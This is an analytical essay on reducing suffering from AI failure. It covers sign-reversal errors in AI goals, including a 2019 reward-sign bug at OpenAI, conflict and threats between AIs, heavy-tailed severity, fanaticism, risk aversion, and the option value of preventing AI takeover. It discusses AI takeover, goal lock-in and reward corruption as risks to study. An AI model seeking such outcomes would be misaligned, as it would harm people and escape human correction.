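Yudkowsky's argument depends on a difference between destroying the world and deliberately causing a fate worse than death. An AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably similar to one that would destroy it, so developers can only try to prevent the errors that would turn one into the other. But an AI has to pick out particular, very bad states of the world to deliberately cause a fate worse than death. He thinks these outcomes are such a small target that developers can stay far away from it, and that removing even a tiny chance of them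 is worthwhile.

An obvious fix is to give the AI a decoy by telling it that the worst possible event is for someone to write a certain meaningless string of characters on paper. If an error reversed the AI's goals, it would fill the universe with harmless pieces of paper. A rival that wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to write the string.

Yudkowsky expects this fix to fail. A capable AI would realize that the event was likely only because its own goals named it, and would leave the decoy out when designing its successor. A better decoy might be an event that would sometimes happen anyway, given just enough weight in the AI's goals that it made a small effort to prevent it.

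Yudkowsky prefers the solution in the last section, which is to leave out a full description of human values. The first powerful AIs would do limited tasks and avoid causing large effects that their operators had not approved. They could still learn from examples, provided that the people labelling the examples gave death and everything worse than death the same label.

A commenter on Arbital, the site where the proposal appeared, pointed out that an AI built this way would be indifferent between human extinction and something worse, and would refuse to help a dying person who begged for death. Another commenter doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning just as much about what they want to avoid, because valuing something means preferring it to an alternative.

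The proposal also conflicts with one of the most direct ways to reduce suffering in a failed future, which is to give the AI a lasting aversion to causing it. Such an AI must be able to recognise suffering, and an error could reverse the aversion and make the AI seek suffering instead. Tomasik makes a rough calculation for a future that would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. Concern for suffering could remove at most that millionth, while a reversal would produce the maximum, so adding the concern would increase expected suffering if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. Tomasik does not conclude that concern for suffering is harmful overall, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

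### A reversed sign at OpenAI

A small error of this kind has already happened. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue stories in ways that people rated as positive and happy. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, which alone would usually have produced incoherent text. But the same bug also reversed a penalty meant to keep the model's writing close to ordinary language, so the model still wrote fluently while training pushed it toward the lowest possible ratings.

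The researchers had told their human raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, but the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the story's opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished. They suggested giving raters a way to stop the process, like the cord Toyota workers can pull to halt the production line.

The episode supports two of the arguments above. One bug affected two parts of the system at once, which is a common-cause failure. The raters' instructions also gave the reversed model a precise target. If the raters had been instructed to treat all unwanted text alike, the model would probably have been less likely to settle on explicit text.

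It is weaker evidence that a reversed sign could cause a catastrophe, because the error was obvious to anyone who read the model's output and the model could not resist correction. A dangerous reversal would have to go unnoticed in testing or happen after testing.

In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) trained reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to prefer harmful advice in one field. The reward models then preferred harmful advice in many other fields too, with little loss of general ability. The researchers reversed the preferences deliberately, so the result shows how far such an error can spread but not how often one would occur.

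### Alignment and conflict between AIs

Alignment can also affect the suffering that comes from threats and wars between AIs. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), Clifton and colleagues ask how far alignment would prevent such conflict. AGI is artificial general intelligence, and an AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. The paper focuses on conflict that the overseers would not endorse.

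How to divide effort depends partly on whether intent alignment is sufficient or necessary to prevent such conflict. If it were sufficient, separate work on conflict would add nothing in the worlds where alignment succeeds. If it were necessary, that work would achieve nothing in the worlds where alignment fails, so c would be 1. Clifton and colleagues argue that under some conditions it is neither.

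Giving an AI the right goals may not be sufficient, because it can still bargain badly. It might lack the skills that cooperation requires, or misunderstand which compromises its overseers would accept. Checking with them would prevent some disasters, but not all. For example, the AI might have to answer an ultimatum before anyone could read it, or might already have made a threat that it could not withdraw.

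Leaving these problems for aligned AIs to solve may not work. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the introduction to the same series, warns that competition in the early stages could make it risky for AIs to adopt the tools that would help them cooperate. Some AIs can avoid conflict by making promises that others can trust and by revealing private information, but these tools can be hard to build and do not help enough if the AIs fail to coordinate or have goals that favour conflict.

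Intent alignment may not be necessary either, because developers might be able to influence how an AI treats its rivals without controlling its other goals. For example, training that removes spite could make a misaligned AI less likely to start a war or carry out a threat, if the training's effects last.

In the P × S model, a war between AIs that both follow their makers' intentions is not an AI failure, so the suffering it causes counts toward R, the residual suffering. Preventing AI failure would make such wars more likely if it led to a world with several powerful, obedient AIs. People who care mainly about suffering should subtract the expected suffering this adds from the benefits of prevention.

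Partial success could also raise S, because threats to create suffering matter most when a misaligned AI faces a rival that shares human values. In the last section's illustration, threats and conflict cause 30% of the suffering in failed futures. Suppose all of that suffering occurs in failures where such a rival exists, and progress at some laboratories raises the share of failures with such a rival from 50% to 60%. S would then rise by 6%, and expected suffering would go up unless the same progress cut P by at least 5.7%.

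## Extreme outcomes, tiny probabilities and risk aversion

The severity term, S, is an average, and in an early example one failure in ten accounted for 91% of it. If real failures vary that much or more, most of the expected harm comes from events that will probably never happen, and people disagree about how much weight to give them.

### How severity might vary

The discussion mostly concerns two statistical distributions. The first, the lognormal, arises when many independent factors multiply. Severity might depend on how many minds an AI creates, what share of them suffer, how intensely and for how long. If those factors vary independently, a lognormal is a natural choice. Its spread depends on a parameter, σ. When σ is 1, about two-thirds of failures have a severity within a factor of 2.7 of the median. When σ is 2, the factor is 7.4.

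A Pareto distribution has a longer tail. The chance that a failure is worse than some level x is proportional to x^−α, where α is the Pareto index. With an index of 1.16, failures worse than x become about 14 times rarer each time x rises tenfold.

The share of S that comes from the worst fraction q of failures is

Φ(σ − z) for a lognormal, and q^(1 − 1/α) for a Pareto

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability q. For the worst 1%, z is 2.33. The table applies these formulas to the running example and shows the effect of making only the worst 1% of failures half as bad.

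| Distribution of severity | Share of S from the worst 1% | Fall in S if those failures were half as bad | New expected disvalue (was 0.200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 4.6% | 0.191 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 18.6% | 0.163 |
| Pareto, index 1.16 | 53% | 26.5% | 0.147 |

With a 20% chance of failure, the worst 1% of failures have a total probability of one in 500.

The distribution matters only for work that affects some failures more than others. A measure that cuts the severity of every failure by 3% cuts S by 3% in all three cases. To achieve the same reduction, a measure that affects only the worst 1% of failures would have to cut their severity by about a third in the first case, but by only 6% in the Pareto case. Likewise, prevention work that averts one failure in a hundred, but never one of the worst 1%, would cut expected suffering by about 0.9% in the first case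 and less than 0.5% in the Pareto case.

### Whether the worst cases dominate

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann asks how unequal the distribution of future suffering is. Baumann suggests several possible tests for whether extreme outcomes dominate. One is whether the worst 1% of outcomes contain more than half of expected suffering. Another is whether the distribution has a Gini coefficient of at least 0.75. The coefficient comes from studies of income, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. Global income has a coefficient between 0.61 and 0.68.

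The lognormal has a Gini coefficient of 0.52 when σ is 1 and 0.84 when σ is 2. For a Pareto distribution the coefficient is 1/(2α − 1), which is 0.76 when α is 1.16. The two tests can give different results. For example, the lognormal with σ = 2 passes the Gini test but fails the other, which it passes only when σ is above about 2.3.

Baumann then looks at other kinds of harm. Deaths in wars seem to follow a Pareto distribution, and researchers often model damage from natural disasters with heavy tails too. People give extra attention to severe wars and disasters, but they rarely plan for an earthquake that kills half of humanity. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their money on the worst crimes.

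Future suffering could be more unequal than any of these, because most futures may contain almost none compared with the physical maximum. Baumann finds this argument only weakly persuasive, since war deaths also span many orders of magnitude, and it isn't clear that the suffering expected from different future world states spans more than about six orders of magnitude. In the Pareto case, the worst 1% of failures account for 53% of S if severity has no upper limit. That share falls to 48% if no failure can be more than a million times as severe as the mildest, and to 34% if the limit is a thousand times.

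Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Worst cases may also be the hardest to improve, perhaps because whatever makes them so bad also makes attempts to help fail. Baumann thinks a lognormal is a plausible model but leaves open the value of σ, which determines how much priority worst cases should get.

Even if there were data on AI failure, they might not settle the question. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits curves to records of war deaths, which are far better evidence than any we have about AI failure. The estimated risk of extinction depended heavily on the type of curve, and reached about 5% at the 95th percentile, which the author considers far too high. Pareto curves fitted only to the deadliest years gave astronomically low estimates, because the tail falls off abruptly once a year's deaths exceed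 about 0.1% of the world's population. A Pareto curve that fits ordinary wars can therefore overestimate the probability of the worst ones.

In *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, published by the Center for Reducing Suffering, Magnus Vinding accepts that the tail may be heavy but disputes what follows from it. Vinding notes that the top 1% of earners in the United States received only about 6% of all income in 2019, and the top 20% together received half. Wealth is more concentrated, and the richest 1% owned 35% of it in 2007, close to the lognormal with σ = 2. But that group still included more than three million people, who had made their money in many different industries. In one large collection of American English, just 0.27% of the vocabulary (135 words) accounts for half of all the text, but 135 separate sources of suffering would still be a lot to work on.

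The worst 1% of AI failures could be just as varied. Suppose they account for 37% of S but come in 20 equally harmful kinds. Halving the severity of all 20 would cut S by 18.6%, but halving just one would cut it by only 0.9%, slightly less than the 1% cut in expected suffering from a unit of prevention. Choosing a single kind is also risky because the worst source of suffering could be one that nobody has thought of. Vinding therefore gives considerable weight to broad work, such as building a larger community of people who study these risks. Narrow work can still be better if researchers find one mechanism, such as spite, that contributes to many of the worst outcomes.

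### Suffering that humanity might prevent

A civilisation can also reduce suffering that others would cause. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* compares humanity to a person born into a world with factory farms. That person will probably add to animal suffering by eating meat, but might become a campaigner who prevents a great deal of it. Similarly, humanity might spread suffering through space, or it might reduce suffering by settling regions that a crueller alien civilisation would otherwise take.

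The size of this second tail depends on how common aliens are. The centre cites an estimate by Lukas Finnveden that, on one disputed way of reasoning about observers, aliens will have colonised 95% of the reachable universe before anyone from Earth arrives. Without humanity, aliens would eventually reach about 70% of the rest, leaving only 1.5% of the total empty. If so, the quality of a civilisation matters far more than whether it expands.

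An AI that had taken over would displace aliens too, so S should be a net figure, which could be negative for some failures. If an AI caused 5 units of suffering in a region where aliens would have caused 8, the failure would reduce total suffering by 3 units. Making that AI less cruel would still reduce suffering, whoever it displaced. The centre similarly favours improving human values and cooperation, which help in both tails, over preventing extinction, which might reduce suffering or increase it.

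### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Suppose someone describes a failure a trillion times as severe as the average and gives it a probability of one in a trillion. It would add 1 unit to expected disvalue, five times the 0.2 units from everything else in the running example. If they then decided it would be a thousand times worse, it would add 1,000 units, and the other 0.2 units would barely affect the total.

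Philosophers call this way of choosing fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines it for gains as the view that, for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain benefit. Reversing the signs gives the version for harms, in which even a tiny chance of suffering is worse than a moderate amount for certain, if the possible suffering is vast enough.

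Most people recoil from this, but it is hard to reject. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9% of the time. The next ticket gives a hundred years and is again 0.1% less likely to work. Each swap looks good. After 50,000 swaps, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

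One way to avoid this ending is to refuse one of the swaps, which means giving up a vastly larger prize to avoid a 0.1% cut in the probability of winning. Beckstead and Thomas call that timidity, and they call accepting the final ticket recklessness. The only other way is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same choice arises with years of suffering.

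Beckstead and Thomas find both options troubling and endorse neither, but they think timidity is even less plausible for suffering than for happiness. The usual justification for timidity is that value has an upper limit, so extra happy years eventually add almost nothing. Applying this to harms would require saying that extra years of misery eventually make things almost no worse, and they see no reason to believe that. A funder could therefore dismiss a tiny chance of vast happiness more easily than a tiny chance of vast suffering.

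Timid views also make choices depend on things nobody can affect. If value has a ceiling, the importance of helping people now depends on how much good has already happened in distant galaxies, because the total might be near the ceiling.

Wilkinson builds a stronger argument from the same idea. It uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose a person prefers a sure, moderate benefit to a gamble with a tiny chance of a huge one, and would do so however much value the past contained. Wilkinson shows that if the person is uncertain in the right way about the total value of life in, for example, the ancient Indus Valley, the gamble dominates once the past is included in both totals. The person must then choose the gamble, while knowing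 that after years of archaeology they would choose the sure benefit, whatever they had found. Wilkinson considers this more absurd than fanaticism.

The argument depends on uncertainty with very heavy tails, and it assumes that people should judge an option by the total value of the universe. Someone who compares only the effects of the choice would leave out the Indus Valley.

### Ignoring small probabilities

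The most direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very unlikely outcomes as impossible. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton has recently defended it, arguing that people live only once and face too few choices for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson replies that moral outcomes depend on the choices of a great many people, so a policy of taking long shots could succeed for the group. This reply works for many separate gambles, such as research on a thousand different diseases. It is less convincing for AI failure, because everyone who works on it is betting on the same event.

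The simplest rule for ignoring tiny probabilities, which is to ignore every outcome below a fixed threshold, gives results that depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. An AI failure with a probability of 20% consists of many possible failures that differ in small details. If one divides it into two million equally likely versions, each has a probability of one in ten million. A rule that ignored anything less likely than one in a million would therefore ignore AI failure entirely.

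Beckstead and Thomas describe a better rule, tail discounting. It ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores both ends of the ranking, except to break ties. The table shows how much of S this would remove in the running example.

| Ignore the worst outcomes with a total probability of | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Lognormal, σ = 2 | Pareto, index 1.16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 | 0.2% | 3% | 26% |
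| One in 1,000 | 6% | 28% | 48% |

The rule therefore matters most when severity has a Pareto tail, which is also when fanaticism is most worrying. But any threshold gives strange results for probabilities close to it. Averting a mild harm just above the threshold would matter more than averting any catastrophe just below it, however severe, even if their probabilities differed by a trillionth of a per cent. Even with the rule, an unlikely outcome slightly above the threshold can outweigh everything else.

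Wilkinson also doubts the intuition behind such rules, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. This is a reason to distrust the feeling that tiny chances don't matter, but it doesn't show that they matter in proportion to their size.

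In the post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values become huge, and thinks people can then set it aside without being irrational. A funder could follow this advice by using P × S for ordinary failures and relying on judgement for the rest. But two funders with different judgements would have no common way to settle their disagreement.

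Concern about AI failure is not fanatical in itself, because a 20% chance is not tiny. Softening that reduces the severity of all failures would also keep its rate of 3% if people ignored the tail. Fanaticism becomes an issue when nearly all of a project's benefit comes from scenarios with a probability of one in a million or less.

### When the average is infinite or undefined

As the Pareto index falls from 1.16 to 1.05, the tail gets heavier and the share of S from the worst 1% of failures rises from 53% to 80%. At an index of 1 or below, the average severity S is infinite, even though every failure has a finite severity. The equal-percentage rule then no longer holds, because 99% of an infinite amount is still infinite. Cutting P by 1%, cutting S by 3% and doing nothing all leave the same infinite expected disvalue.

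Limiting severity makes the average finite again, but the answer then depends on the limit. At an index of 1, S is about 15 times the mildest severity if the worst possible failure is a million times as bad as the mildest, and about 29 times if it is a trillion times as bad. Doubling S halves the weight on suffering at which softening becomes better than prevention. As S grows without limit and the upside, V, stays fixed, that weight approaches zero, and only the rates of the two kinds of work matter.

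If the value of good futures has a heavy tail as well, the expected value may not exist. Wilkinson (2022), in *The unexpected value of the future*, illustrates this with the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose two tails shrink slowly. The positive half contributes infinite value and the negative half infinite disvalue, so their sum is undefined. Someone who ranks options only by expected value could not compare any two of them, or even judge an option equal to itself.

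Wilkinson argues that the real future has a distribution with an undefined average. One argument is that any nonzero chance of a future gamble with an undefined average makes the whole average undefined, though Wilkinson admits that people may know nobody will ever run such a gamble. In the more serious argument, Wilkinson models the distant future, beyond the time for which anyone has useful evidence, as a set of isolated civilisations that can each found new ones.

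Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory that can still rank such options. Some risk-averse theories can also limit the effect of the tails, which Wilkinson regards as a surprising argument for risk aversion. Simple cases don't require an average, since a measure that makes every failure less severe and changes nothing else is an improvement, however heavy the tail. But this does not help a funder choose between prevention and softening, because prevention does more good if it averts a failure, and softening does more if the failure happens anyway.

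Infinite outcomes are even harder to handle. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given weak further assumptions, anyone who is reckless about finite amounts must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any certain finite one. The same reasoning applies to infinite suffering. A funder who followed it would ignore every AI failure that causes only finite harm and look only for ways to change the probability of one that causes infinite suffering.

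### What insurance economists found

Risk-averse people would accept a somewhat worse average outcome to reduce uncertainty. Economists have found that risk aversion is always a reason to spend more on self-insurance, which makes a loss smaller, but not always a reason to spend more on self-protection, which makes a loss less likely.

As Courbage and colleagues explain, Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person always chooses more self-insurance. Like ordinary insurance, self-insurance leaves the person with less money if all goes well but more if the loss happens. By contrast, someone who pays for self-protection and suffers the loss anyway is worse off than if they had done nothing.

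Suppose a household with $20,000 might lose $10,000, and spending $1,000 on locks cuts the chance of that loss by ten percentage points. The locks reduce the expected loss by $1,000, which is exactly what they cost.

| Chance of loss | Standard deviation of the household's wealth | Amount left if the loss happens |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from 20% to 10% | Falls from $4,000 to $3,000 | Falls from $10,000 to $9,000 |
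| Falls from 90% to 80% | Rises from $3,000 to $4,000 | Falls from $10,000 to $9,000 |

The locks make the household's wealth more predictable when the loss is unlikely, but less predictable when it is very likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt found that, for people who care only about the average and variance of their wealth, more risk aversion raises spending on self-protection if the initial chance of loss is below one half and lowers it if above. For other people, the threshold depends on their preferences.

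Spending on self-protection also depends on what economists call prudence, the wish to hold extra money when facing a risk. When the chance of a loss is about one half, a prudent person spends less on self-protection than someone indifferent to risk, because the money is useful if the loss happens. This assumes the spending and the possible loss come at the same time. If the spending comes first, a prudent person spends more, because it improves their prospects in the later period, when they face the risk.

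The result for self-insurance has an exception that matters for fail-safe measures. If a protective device may not work, a more risk-averse person might buy less of it, because the worst outcome is then to pay for the device and still suffer the full loss. Buying more makes that outcome worse. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect.

### From money to moral value

These results do not transfer directly to AI failure. A funder's research budget is trivial compared with the loss of humanity's future, so a failed attempt at prevention leaves the world hardly worse off than no attempt. This removes most of the reason for a threshold at one half. The funder still has to choose between the two kinds of work, since money spent on prevention cannot also be spent on making a failure less severe.

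The reason for being risk-averse is also weaker for moral value than for money. A second $10,000 is usually less useful to a household than the first, which is enough to make it cautious about money, but the millionth mind in agony suffers as much as the first. Wilkinson argues that a unit of moral value is worth one unit by definition, however many there are already. Anyone who is risk-averse about moral value must therefore object to the risk itself.

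One way to express that objection is to make harm grow faster than severity. Suppose harm equals severity to the power 1.5, so that a failure 100 times as severe counts as 1,000 times as bad. A 3% cut in severity then cuts expected harm by about 4.5%, while a 1% cut in the probability of failure still cuts it by 1%. If only suffering counts, the benefit of softening rises from 3 times that of prevention to 4.5 times, in line with the economists' result for self-insurance.

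Reliability also matters more under the new measure. One fail-safe might always halve severity, while another has an even chance of removing all suffering or none. Both have the same effect on S, but by the new measure the first cuts harm by 65% and the second by 50%.

This form of risk aversion about losses makes extremes much more important, whereas risk aversion about gains can reduce the influence of a heavy tail. In the lognormal case, the worst 1% of failures would account for 20% of the harm instead of 9% with σ = 1, and for 75% instead of 37% with σ = 2. In the Pareto case, the expected harm becomes infinite.

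The philosopher Lara Buchak developed another approach, risk-weighted expected utility. It leaves the value of each outcome alone and changes the weight of its probability, giving more to the worst outcomes and less to the best. For an option with two outcomes, the value is

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where p is the probability of the best outcome and r is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) is p^1.5, the person values an even chance of 100 units at about 35. Such a person is clearly cautious, yet in the running example the suffering weight at which softening overtakes prevention moves only from 50 to 46. Caution makes both kinds of work more valuable by similar amounts. The theory doesn't prevent fanaticism either, as Beckstead and Thomas note, unless there is also a limit on how good or bad outcomes can be.

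Risk aversion can have a much larger effect on whether survival is desirable. Suppose survival brings a one-in-10,000 chance of a vast happy future and a one-in-a-million chance of an equally vast miserable one, and that all other futures are negligible by comparison. By expected value, the happy future counts 100 times as much. With the same r, the happy future's weight falls to one in a million and the miserable future's rises to 1.5 in a million. A painless extinction would then look better than survival.

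The conclusion is fragile, because survival would be better again if the miserable future were ten times less likely. Many people would also take it as a reason to reject the theory, at least for moral choices. A defender of the theory could reply that expected value theory has alarming implications of its own, and that people choosing for others should be especially careful about the worst outcomes, as a surgeon might be with an unconscious patient. Someone who counts only total wellbeing has no obvious reason to defer to other people's attitudes to risk.

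For AI failure, the effect of risk aversion depends on who would control the worst futures. If most of those futures come from misaligned AI, extra concern about the worst outcomes strengthens the case both for preventing failure and for making it less severe. If most come from cruel regimes that keep control of their AI, that concern weakens the case for prevention, because prevention makes it more likely that humans, including such regimes, stay in control.

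Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares several alternatives to expected value in an overview of its work on how donors should choose between causes. Aversion to bad outcomes generally favours reducing existential risk. But aversion to the possibility that one's own efforts will achieve nothing or make things worse generally favours safer projects, such as proven help for people alive today. Rethink Priorities thinks this second kind of aversion is common and that researchers have neglected it.

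It also affects the comparison between prevention and softening. In the running example, a unit of prevention has a 0.2% chance of averting a failure and otherwise achieves nothing. A unit of softening that makes every failure 3% less severe has a 20% chance of helping, but the benefit is far smaller. Applying r to the difference each project makes, instead of to the state of the world, reduces prevention's lead at equal weights from 34 to 1 to about 3.4 to 1. Softening then becomes better once the suffering weight passes about 3.4, instead of 50.

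That advantage shrinks if softening also has only a small chance of working. If the 3% is really a 3% chance of removing all the suffering, the suffering weight has to exceed about 24. The advantage disappears if the work could easily backfire. The project in the earlier example had a 60% chance of cutting severity by 3% and a 40% chance of raising it by 2%. Its average effect is good, but a person with this attitude would give it a negative value and refuse to fund it.

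Rethink Priorities also considers people who dislike relying on probabilities that are little more than guesses. They would rate a project lower if its value varied greatly across plausible estimates. Softening's rate could be 3%, zero or negative, so they would probably fund research to find out which before funding a particular measure.

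## The option value of keeping humans in control

Prevention can also be worth supporting because it keeps choices open until better information arrives, a benefit economists call option value. If humans keep control of the future, they can go on learning, including about ethics, and correct their mistakes. For example, they might discover that some of their software suffers and stop running it. An AI that takes over may permanently lock in its goals. Prevention could therefore be right even for someone who doesn't know whether the future will be good, because it leaves later decisions to people who may know more.

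Bostrom wrote in 2013 that if people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, there is "a great option value" in preserving their ability to recognise value and steer towards it. MacAskill wrote in 2014 that a surviving humanity could still let itself die out later or, more realistically, shrink its population, but nobody can reverse extinction. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, quotes both passages and agrees that civilisation meets two of the usual conditions for a valuable option: people may or may not need it later, and they can't get it back once it is gone. However, an option has little value if the people who hold it in the future can't or won't use it.

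### A two-stage decision

Suppose a funder thinks that human expansion into space is equally likely to be good, with a value of 100, or bad, at −300. If humanity dies out, nobody else settles space and the value is 0. If people were certain to expand even after learning that the result would be bad, survival would be worth −100 on average, and the funder would have no reason to protect it.

Now suppose there are two decisions. People today decide whether to preserve the choice. Later decision-makers find out whether expansion would be good or bad, and with probability q they act on what they learn, expanding only if it would be good. Otherwise they expand regardless. If g is the probability that expansion is good, G the gain if it is and B the loss if it isn't, survival is worth

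g × G − (1 − q) × (1 − g) × B

Preserving the choice is worthwhile when this is above zero, or when

q > 1 − (g × G) / [(1 − g) × B]

| Chance that expansion is good (g) | Gain if good (G) | Loss if bad (B) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 300 | None needed |
| 50% | 100 | 300 | 67% |
| 50% | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 20% | 100 | 300 | 92% |

An optimist in the first row would protect survival even if nobody learned anything. The argument matters most to people in the other rows, who need to be fairly confident in their descendants to justify protecting survival. For someone who gives happiness no weight, G is zero, so the expected value of survival is at most zero.

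Later people could also make the opposite mistake and stay at home when expansion would be good. If they chose wrongly with probability 1 − q in each case, the break-even point in the second row would rise from 67% to 75%.

### What later decision-makers would need

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz defend work to reduce extinction risk but think option value adds little to the case for it. To turn down a bad expansion, future people would need good enough values, a good enough understanding of what expansion would be like, and the willingness and ability to act on moral reasons despite strong economic incentives. A little progress on all three wouldn't help if future people still fell short on one. If the three conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 87% for q to reach 67%.

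They would also have to coordinate so well that nobody expanded alone. If 100 groups could each launch a settlement and each had a 99% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them held back would be only 37%.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled these considerations for a future whose value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units, and estimated the option value at 0.07. If the possible values follow a bell curve centred on zero, decision-makers who never made a mistake would add about 0.22, roughly three times as much.

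### Gloor's objection

Gloor thinks the argument mostly fails because it relies on careful, compassionate people being in charge, and if such people were in charge, most bad futures would already have been averted. The greater danger is that events become irreversible and such people never gain control.

In the two-stage model, q matters only when expansion is bad, because people who ignore the evidence expand anyway. Suppose later decision-makers would act on the evidence 95% of the time if expansion were good but only 45% of the time if it were bad, perhaps because the cruelty or carelessness that made it bad would also stop them from acting on the evidence. Their average reliability is 70%, just above the break-even point, but survival is worth −32.5 because only the 45% affects the result.

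Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the same problem with invented values for four equally likely futures. The futures differ in whether indifferent or good actors are in control, and in whether the right moral view, after ideal reflection, focuses on preventing harm or also values creating good things.

| Who is in control, and which moral view is right | Value without the option | Value with the option |
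|---|---|---|
| Indifferent actors, harm-focused view | −100 | −100 |
| Good actors, harm-focused view | −10 | 0 |
| Indifferent actors, balanced view | −5 | −5 |
| Good actors, balanced view | 100 | 100 |

Only good actors would stop a harmful expansion, and their expansions would have done relatively little harm. The average rises from −3.75 to −1.25 but remains negative, and the option removes only about 9% of the expected harm.

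Rozendal reaches a similar conclusion by asking whether future people could change course and would want to. The option has value only if both are true, but people so capable and well-meaning would probably have made the future good already. A small group might also misuse the option by ending a future that was going very well.

A 2023 post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collects several versions of this objection. It concludes that some effort should go towards preventing the worst outcomes in advance, though it doesn't recommend raising the risk of extinction. DiGiovanni, one of the critics it quotes, adds that people might settle space before they have reflected enough. The distances between their colonies could then make it very hard to coordinate on anything they learned later.

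### What is left of the argument

Gloor still accepts three forms of option value. First, some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after long reflection, and people in control could reduce it. Second, they would know more about the world and might discover, for instance, that failing to prevent suffering elsewhere in the universe is a greater danger than causing new suffering. Third, if most people came to value very happy futures after long reflection, they would probably create more of what they valued, which would make the future better by upside-focused standards than it looks to someone who is still undecided.

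Gloor doesn't think this makes preventing extinction a top priority for someone who gives upside-focused views only a small probability, but considers it highly relevant once that probability is substantial. Brauner and Grosse-Holz likewise expect more option value when people are unsure about ethics than when they doubt their descendants' motives. Someone who can't decide how much suffering matters has good reason to let future people decide, unless they fear that those people will be selfish.

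One reader of the 2023 post objected that its title could put people off preserving options in general, although its argument was only about extinction. Another thought avoiding a bad permanent arrangement was worthwhile whether or not the future was good overall. The post's author replied that even a bad arrangement might prevent something worse. For example, a permanent ban on settling space would be a great loss if expansion were good, but would avert a disaster if expansion were bad.

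### Extinction and AI takeover

So far, we have assumed that the universe stays empty if humans don't survive. That is a reasonable simplification for some kinds of extinction but not for AI takeover, since the AI would probably expand through space. In a *Discussion Thread* (2025) on whether to prevent extinction or improve the futures where we survive, Cotton-Barratt wrote that AI risk is almost entirely about improving those futures, even if all the humans die, and that the extinction of all intelligence from Earth seemed to be mostly a risk from future wars.

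The table shows how the alternative changes the break-even point for the funder who thinks human expansion is equally likely to be worth 100 or −300.

| What happens if humans lose control | Value | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|
| AI expands and creates some value | 25 | 83% |
| Nobody expands | 0 | 67% |
| AI expands and does moderate harm | −50 | 33% |
| AI expands and does as much harm as humans who never learn | −100 | 0% |

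Someone who expects an AI's expansion to be harmful therefore needs much less faith in future people to support preventing takeover than to support preventing extinction from other causes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz draw the same distinction when they consider the moral view most sceptical of their case. That view focuses on harm, differs from most people's and is very unlikely to change. They think that even on this view, preventing AI takeover is probably good, while targeted work against other extinction risks looks roughly neutral.

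DiGiovanni offers a test for people who think human expansion would be bad. Let p be the probability that something else expands if humans don't. Keeping humans around reduces harm only if the alternative would be more than 1/p times as bad as human expansion. Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that p is about 30% after extinction, so the alternative would have to be more than 3.3 times as bad. After an AI takeover, p might be 90%, so it would only have to be more than 1.1 times as bad. DiGiovanni doubts that misaligned AI meets even the lower threshold, and tentatively thinks it might cause slightly less suffering than humans would.

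Some fail-safe measures could also preserve part of the choice. Sotala and Gloor suggest a backup goal that buys time for people to work on alignment. If this worked, it would give humans another chance to decide. Removing spite from an AI wouldn't do this, although it might reduce suffering more.

### Whether human control would reduce suffering

For someone who counts only suffering, prevention helps only if the residual suffering, R, is lower than S. Suppose R is 2 if people never correct their mistakes and 0.2 if they do. If q is the probability that they do, the expected value of R is 2 − 1.8q, which is lower than the running example's S of 1 when q is above about 56%.

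Softening would still be the better use of the next unit of effort. Even if people were certain to correct their mistakes, a unit of prevention would lower expected suffering by only 0.0016, compared with 0.006 for softening. For these people, option value can be a reply to the objection that prevention does harm, but it can't make prevention the priority in this example.

There are some reasons to expect people in control to reduce R. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future people's values will probably overlap with what we would value after reflection or be unrelated to it, and are unlikely to be its exact opposite. Indifferent people can still cause enormous suffering, as factory farming shows, but even a little concern might prevent much of this if most digital workers could be nearly as productive without suffering. Laws can also restrain a cruel minority. If 5% of people wanted to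 hurt some group and the other 95% objected, fewer than 5% would probably do it.

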